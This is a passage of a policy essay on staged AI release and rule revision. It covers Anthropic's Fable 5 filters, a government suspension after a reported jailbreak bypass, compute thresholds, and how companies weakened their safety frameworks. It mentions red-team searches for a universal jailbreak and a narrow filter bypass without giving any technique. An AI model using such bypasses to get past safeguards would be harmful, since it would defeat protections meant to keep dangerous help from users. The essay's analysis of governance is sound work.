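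Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said that a general release would need robust safeguards that the company had not yet developed and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as strong enough. Outsiders could not tell what had changed in those seven days, though the earlier statement may have been loosely worded, since the company had been working on the safeguards for months. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the condition was met, so in Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, the developer raised its own limit.

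The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 has filters that send some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These include requests about cybersecurity and most biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the underlying model. Anthropic said the filters redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. AI developers can therefore limit what a product does as well as who uses it, giving everybody the safer abilities and a few vetted users the rest. A drug company, by contrast, can't remove one dangerous effect for most patients and leave it in for specialists.

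Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the filters across a wide range of harmful requests. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the government responded to a report of a much narrower bypass by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut out everyone.

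Anthropic complied the same day, so the withdrawal was much easier than Makena's, but deciding when to withdraw was difficult. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) protested that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from any leading developer. The company later tested weaker models and found that they could do what the report described. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

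A false alarm that lasts 18 days does much less harm than a dangerous product that stays on sale for four years, so a government can reasonably suspend a model on weaker evidence than it would need to ban one. But the suspension also took the strongest tool away from defenders, and companies can't plan around orders issued without stated criteria. Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. The company has also promised officials earlier access to test new models, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. It could serve the same purpose for AI as a trial's main outcome does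 for a drug, if somebody other than the developers decides which score leads to a suspension.

### What a limited release cannot reveal

Small trials miss rare harms. The median trial behind the cancer approvals had 143 patients. If all of them took the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 200 would be absent from about half of trials of this size. Regulators can accept this because the side effect would continue at about the same rate after approval, and doctors could report it.

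The problem is worse for misuse of AI. Suppose one user in a million would use a model for a serious attack, and that 20,000 people have access in the restricted stage (both figures are invented). Even if these people were typical of the public, the chance that any of them was an attacker would be only 2%, whereas 100 million users would include about 100 attackers. The developer also chooses people for the restricted stage because they are trustworthy, which makes an attacker among them even less likely. A drug trial tests patients who resemble the later patients, but months of good behaviour by vetted security teams are little evidence of what criminals would do. Testers who try to break the safeguards provide more relevant evidence, and a developer can collect it before any release.

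A limited release also misses delayed and widely spread harms. If a chatbot slowly weakens students' writing ability, nobody will see it in a trial of a few months, and once every school uses the chatbot, there is no comparison group without it. Governments could partly fix this by first introducing such systems in randomly chosen schools or offices and measuring the difference for a year or two. That would be much closer to a drug trial than most AI sandboxes are. It would still miss effects that appear only when nearly everybody uses AI, such as changes in what employers expect from school leavers.

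AI developers also replace their products too quickly for confirmation on the FDA's timescale. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and by 1 September it had released Fable 5.1 and the more restricted Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A three-year confirmatory study would describe a model that hardly anybody still used. Regulators would learn more by studying things that last from one model to the next, such as a type of safeguard or the use of AI for a particular job, and then checking quickly whether each new model is similar enough for the results to apply.

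Anthropic's stages applied only to Anthropic, whereas a drug regulator can keep every version of an unapproved medicine off the legal market. Anthropic expected many competitors to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A competitor that published its model's weights could not withdraw them later.

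## How AI rules and company safety policies have been revised so far

Only a government can impose staged release on every developer, and it would probably want to change the rules for doing so later. Governments and companies have already revised several of the AI rules they wrote in the past few years. The table lists the main revisions and how long each earlier version had existed.

| Rule or policy | Earlier version | Revision | Months between | Main effect |
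|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | First draft, April 2021 | Political agreement, December 2023 | 32 | Added duties |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 | Revoked |
| OpenAI's risk framework | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | Mostly loosened |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | Amended early 2026 | About 9 | Loosened |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 | Loosened |
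| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force August 2024 | July 2026 | 24 | Postponed duties |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 | Dropped |

Every rule and policy in the table changed within three years of its first version, which is faster than US law on toxic chemicals changed. The table leaves out rules that nobody has changed, so it can't show how often AI rules change in general. Six of the seven revisions removed, weakened or postponed duties, and the exception was a change to a draft. The reasons for these changes matter more than their speed, because advocates of adaptive policy want rules to follow the evidence.

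### The EU's AI Act

Lawmakers added the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models because ChatGPT did not fit the original draft. As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties for such models. The final law kept the binding duties, but they did not apply until August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Even at the slower doubling time of seven months, the METR time horizon would have grown about 24-fold in that period.

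The European Commission can change parts of the EU AI Act without a new law by adopting "delegated acts", which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, usually within three months. The Commission can use them to change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, or to add a use of AI to the high-risk list if it falls within an area the Act already covers, such as hiring or education. Article 7(3) also lets the Commission remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection, although *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* states that the Commission cannot remove uses. Adding a new area or changing the definition of an AI system requires a full amendment.

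Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also report on wider questions, such as whether the enforcement system works, by August 2028 and every four years after that. It proposes amendments only if it thinks they are necessary.

Schrepel scored the AI Act and seven other EU digital laws, all adopted between 2022 and 2024, on fourteen criteria of adaptability. About three quarters require someone to collect data on the law's effects, but only two require machine-readable reports. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires real-time monitoring, and only for the largest platforms. Six laws contain phrases like "where appropriate" that make reviews optional in practice, and only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. The AI Act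 did better than most. It is one of two that call for a concrete way to measure performance, and it created a board of national representatives that can suggest amendments.

Part of the Commission's monopoly comes from the EU treaties, which generally let only the Commission propose legislation, so the drafters of a single Act could not have removed that part. They could, however, have required a review when a measured quantity crossed a threshold. Schrepel's scores also describe what the laws provide for, so a law with a poor score may still change quickly if the Commission wants it to.

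In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that came into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. Schrepel had expected a full amendment to take years. The Omnibus postponed most duties on high-risk systems. According to the Portuguese law firm VdA, the duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

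The EU's official reason for the delay was that it wanted technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The standards bodies were well behind schedule, and the Commission had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked the Commission for a two-year pause in July 2025.

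The Commission first proposed a trigger instead of new dates. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than a backstop date. Lawmakers dropped the trigger and kept only the backstop dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the high-risk rules will now start at the end of 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

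The Omnibus also tightened the Act. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports that, from 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added this ban to the Commission's proposal after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. The ban takes effect about eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for a statute. Lawmakers already had a bill in progress to which they could add it, and almost nobody wanted to defend the practice.

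The EU can evidently amend its AI law within a year when a deadline is close. But because the high-risk duties had never applied, the Commission had no evidence of how much they would protect people or what they would actually cost. It had learned only that the preparations were late. This comes close to what McCray and colleagues called changing without learning.

### Compute thresholds

The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in the executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models above it had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety tests. Probably no model had yet used that much computation, so the number was a guess about where new dangers would begin. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished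 a regulation to make the reporting regular. California later put the same threshold into SB 53, New York also used it, and the FRONTIER Act would apply it nationally.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. When lawmakers agreed on this threshold in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. One was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

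Only three years after Biden's order, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. backslashN notes that the figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. A reply in the same thread says that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, could still be above the threshold.

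Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. Four days earlier David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks worried about the cost to smaller developers, and said that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations used for leading models. That figure may be right for the largest models, but 10^27 is at least ten times what Anthropic used for most of its own. Legislators choosing a threshold that week would have relied on estimates like his.

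As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed computation threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every h months, then after t months a developer with C operations can train a model that would have taken C × 2^(t/h) at the start. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that h was about 8 months for language models. If that rate continued, a developer using 10^26 operations in December 2026, 38 months after Biden signed the executive order, could train a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations at the signing. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, officials would have had to lower it to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold. Given the study's wide margin of error, the factor of 27 could be as low as 7 or as high as about 190.

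A legislature could also have a good reason to raise the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and a rule meant for a handful of leading developers starts to cover many others. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the rule's purpose, which could be to cover every model above some level of danger or only the largest projects. Choosing a better threshold in 2023 would not have settled this. The people who can change the threshold also have different powers to do so.

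| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce, in either direction |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, in either direction, unless the Parliament or member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |

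The EU's version has the further advantage that its threshold only creates a presumption. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users, so it could deal with an unusually capable small model without changing the threshold for everyone. This works only if the Commission finds out about the model and has staff who can judge it, so it depends on the expertise that Winter and Bullock want governments to build.

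Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, warned in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that computation thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Her warning now looks correct. Computation still has an advantage over capability tests, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A government can reasonably use computation to decide which companies must report early, but should not treat models below the threshold as safe.

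### Colorado, New York and California

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it started. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

Colorado's original AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement drops this duty and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties to inform people and keep records. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half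 years after Polis signed the first version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes a pending legal challenge by xAI, which could delay the start further.

The change followed industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 version had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time". By 2026 legislators had learned a good deal about what companies would fight, but no company had ever had to follow the law, so they still did not know whether it would reduce discrimination.

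The long wait before the law's start date was meant to give people time to fix it, and in a sense it did, but it helped the law's opponents more than its supporters. Companies could already estimate what compliance would cost them, while nobody had yet kept a job or got a loan because of the law. A legislature that wants to learn from a rule therefore has to let at least part of it take effect. Colorado and the EU both weakened or delayed their AI rules before the rules had gained many defenders, which is some evidence against Winter and Bullock's worry that bad early rules would persist. Path dependence is probably a bigger danger once companies have hired compliance staff and an inspection industry has grown up.

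New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The deal removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York still requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An office in the state's financial regulator will publish yearly reports on how the law is working, but there will be no results to assess until the law takes effect in January 2027.

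SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a way to produce evidence for later rules by making companies disclose how they manage risks and letting the state check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has since passed a similar law. This approach is the most promising attempt so far at planned adaptation in AI law, because it will produce evidence before legislators have to decide on stricter duties.

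The first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. The state department would have good reason to recommend a different threshold, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt its recommendation. *Trust but Verify* also warns that California's early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, will shape its approach for years.

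SB 53 lets companies decide much of what their safety policies contain. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore requires a developer to disclose that it has weakened its policy, but does not prevent it from doing so.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

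In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks. The framework originally covered four risks, including persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe, but OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. The new framework covers a capability only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and would either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

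Keeping the strictest process for irreversible harms is sensible, and it follows from the argument about option value. But it isn't obvious that the harms from persuasion are reversible. If a propaganda campaign changed the result of an election, OpenAI could ban the accounts responsible but could not reverse the result. Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies had access to much the same research on persuasion and moved in opposite directions, so the evidence alone can't explain OpenAI's decision.

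OpenAI also gave itself permission to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that OpenAI was quietly reducing its commitments and pointed out that it no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

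Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026. The policy was the best-known example of if-then commitments. If a model reached a dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

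Anthropic's safety policy had worked at least once. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its newest model would help someone build chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the policy's stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

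One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite is that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such a study takes so long that more powerful models exist by the time it ends, which is good evidence of a weakness in triggers generally.

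Another reason was that one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had foreseen this problem in 2023 and hoped that by the time models became so capable, governments would see the danger and help, but they did not. The original policy did not rely on a forecast of when dangerous capabilities would arrive, but it did rely on a long-range forecast about politics, which was wrong.

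The remaining reason was competition. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". A pause by one company accomplishes little if its rivals reach the same point a few months later. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is only worth making if the company will keep it even when doing so hurts its business.

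Critics therefore see the revision as a weakening of Anthropic's commitments, while Anthropic sees it as flexibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some no longer rely on any AI company's safety promises. thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

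The timing of several changes supports the critics. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for automated AI research. In both cases the company relaxed a rule shortly before following it could have become burdensome. The timing may have an innocent explanation, since people examine a rule most closely when they are about to have to follow it.

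Other changes fit the critics' account less well. The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes let outsiders learn more, and they follow the same pattern as in Colorado and New York, where legislators dropped duties to prevent harm and kept duties to disclose.

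Even a clarification can change how strict a rule is. One of Anthropic's thresholds referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. This could mean either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant capabilities, and described the change as minor. That autumn its staff estimated that AI had made them about 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the models' improvement was only about twofold. If the threshold had referred to researcher productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it much sooner.

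Whether weakening a rule is flexibility or erosion depends largely on who can approve the change and what they have to show. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on genetic engineering after researchers tested the danger directly. The Environmental Protection Agency has to justify a weaker soot limit in a public procedure, and opponents can challenge it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI needed only their own approval to weaken their frameworks. SB 53 lets companies give notice up to 30 days after a change, which is too late for anyone to object before it takes effect. A legislature could instead let companies tighten their frameworks immediately but require them to publish any weakening some months in advance, with an outside assessment of the reasons.

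Such a rule would lead companies to promise less, because they couldn't easily withdraw a promise later. Anthropic left the safeguards for its highest capability levels mostly undefined in 2023, partly because it did not know what they should be. If it had expected a regulator to hold it to every detail, it might have left the lower levels vague too. So a legislature would have to set some minimum requirements itself and keep them up to date.

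A shared limit would address the problem of competition more directly. A little over nine months after Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, Kaplan responded to Pachocki's proposal for limits based partly on pretraining loss, writing that he was eager to work with other developers on common measures for pacing AI. A developer can measure loss far more precisely than it can judge whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so there would be less room for argument about whether a model had crossed the limit. But loss is a less direct measure of danger, and developers would need a way to revise the limit without each of them pressing to loosen it whenever it was about to constrain them.
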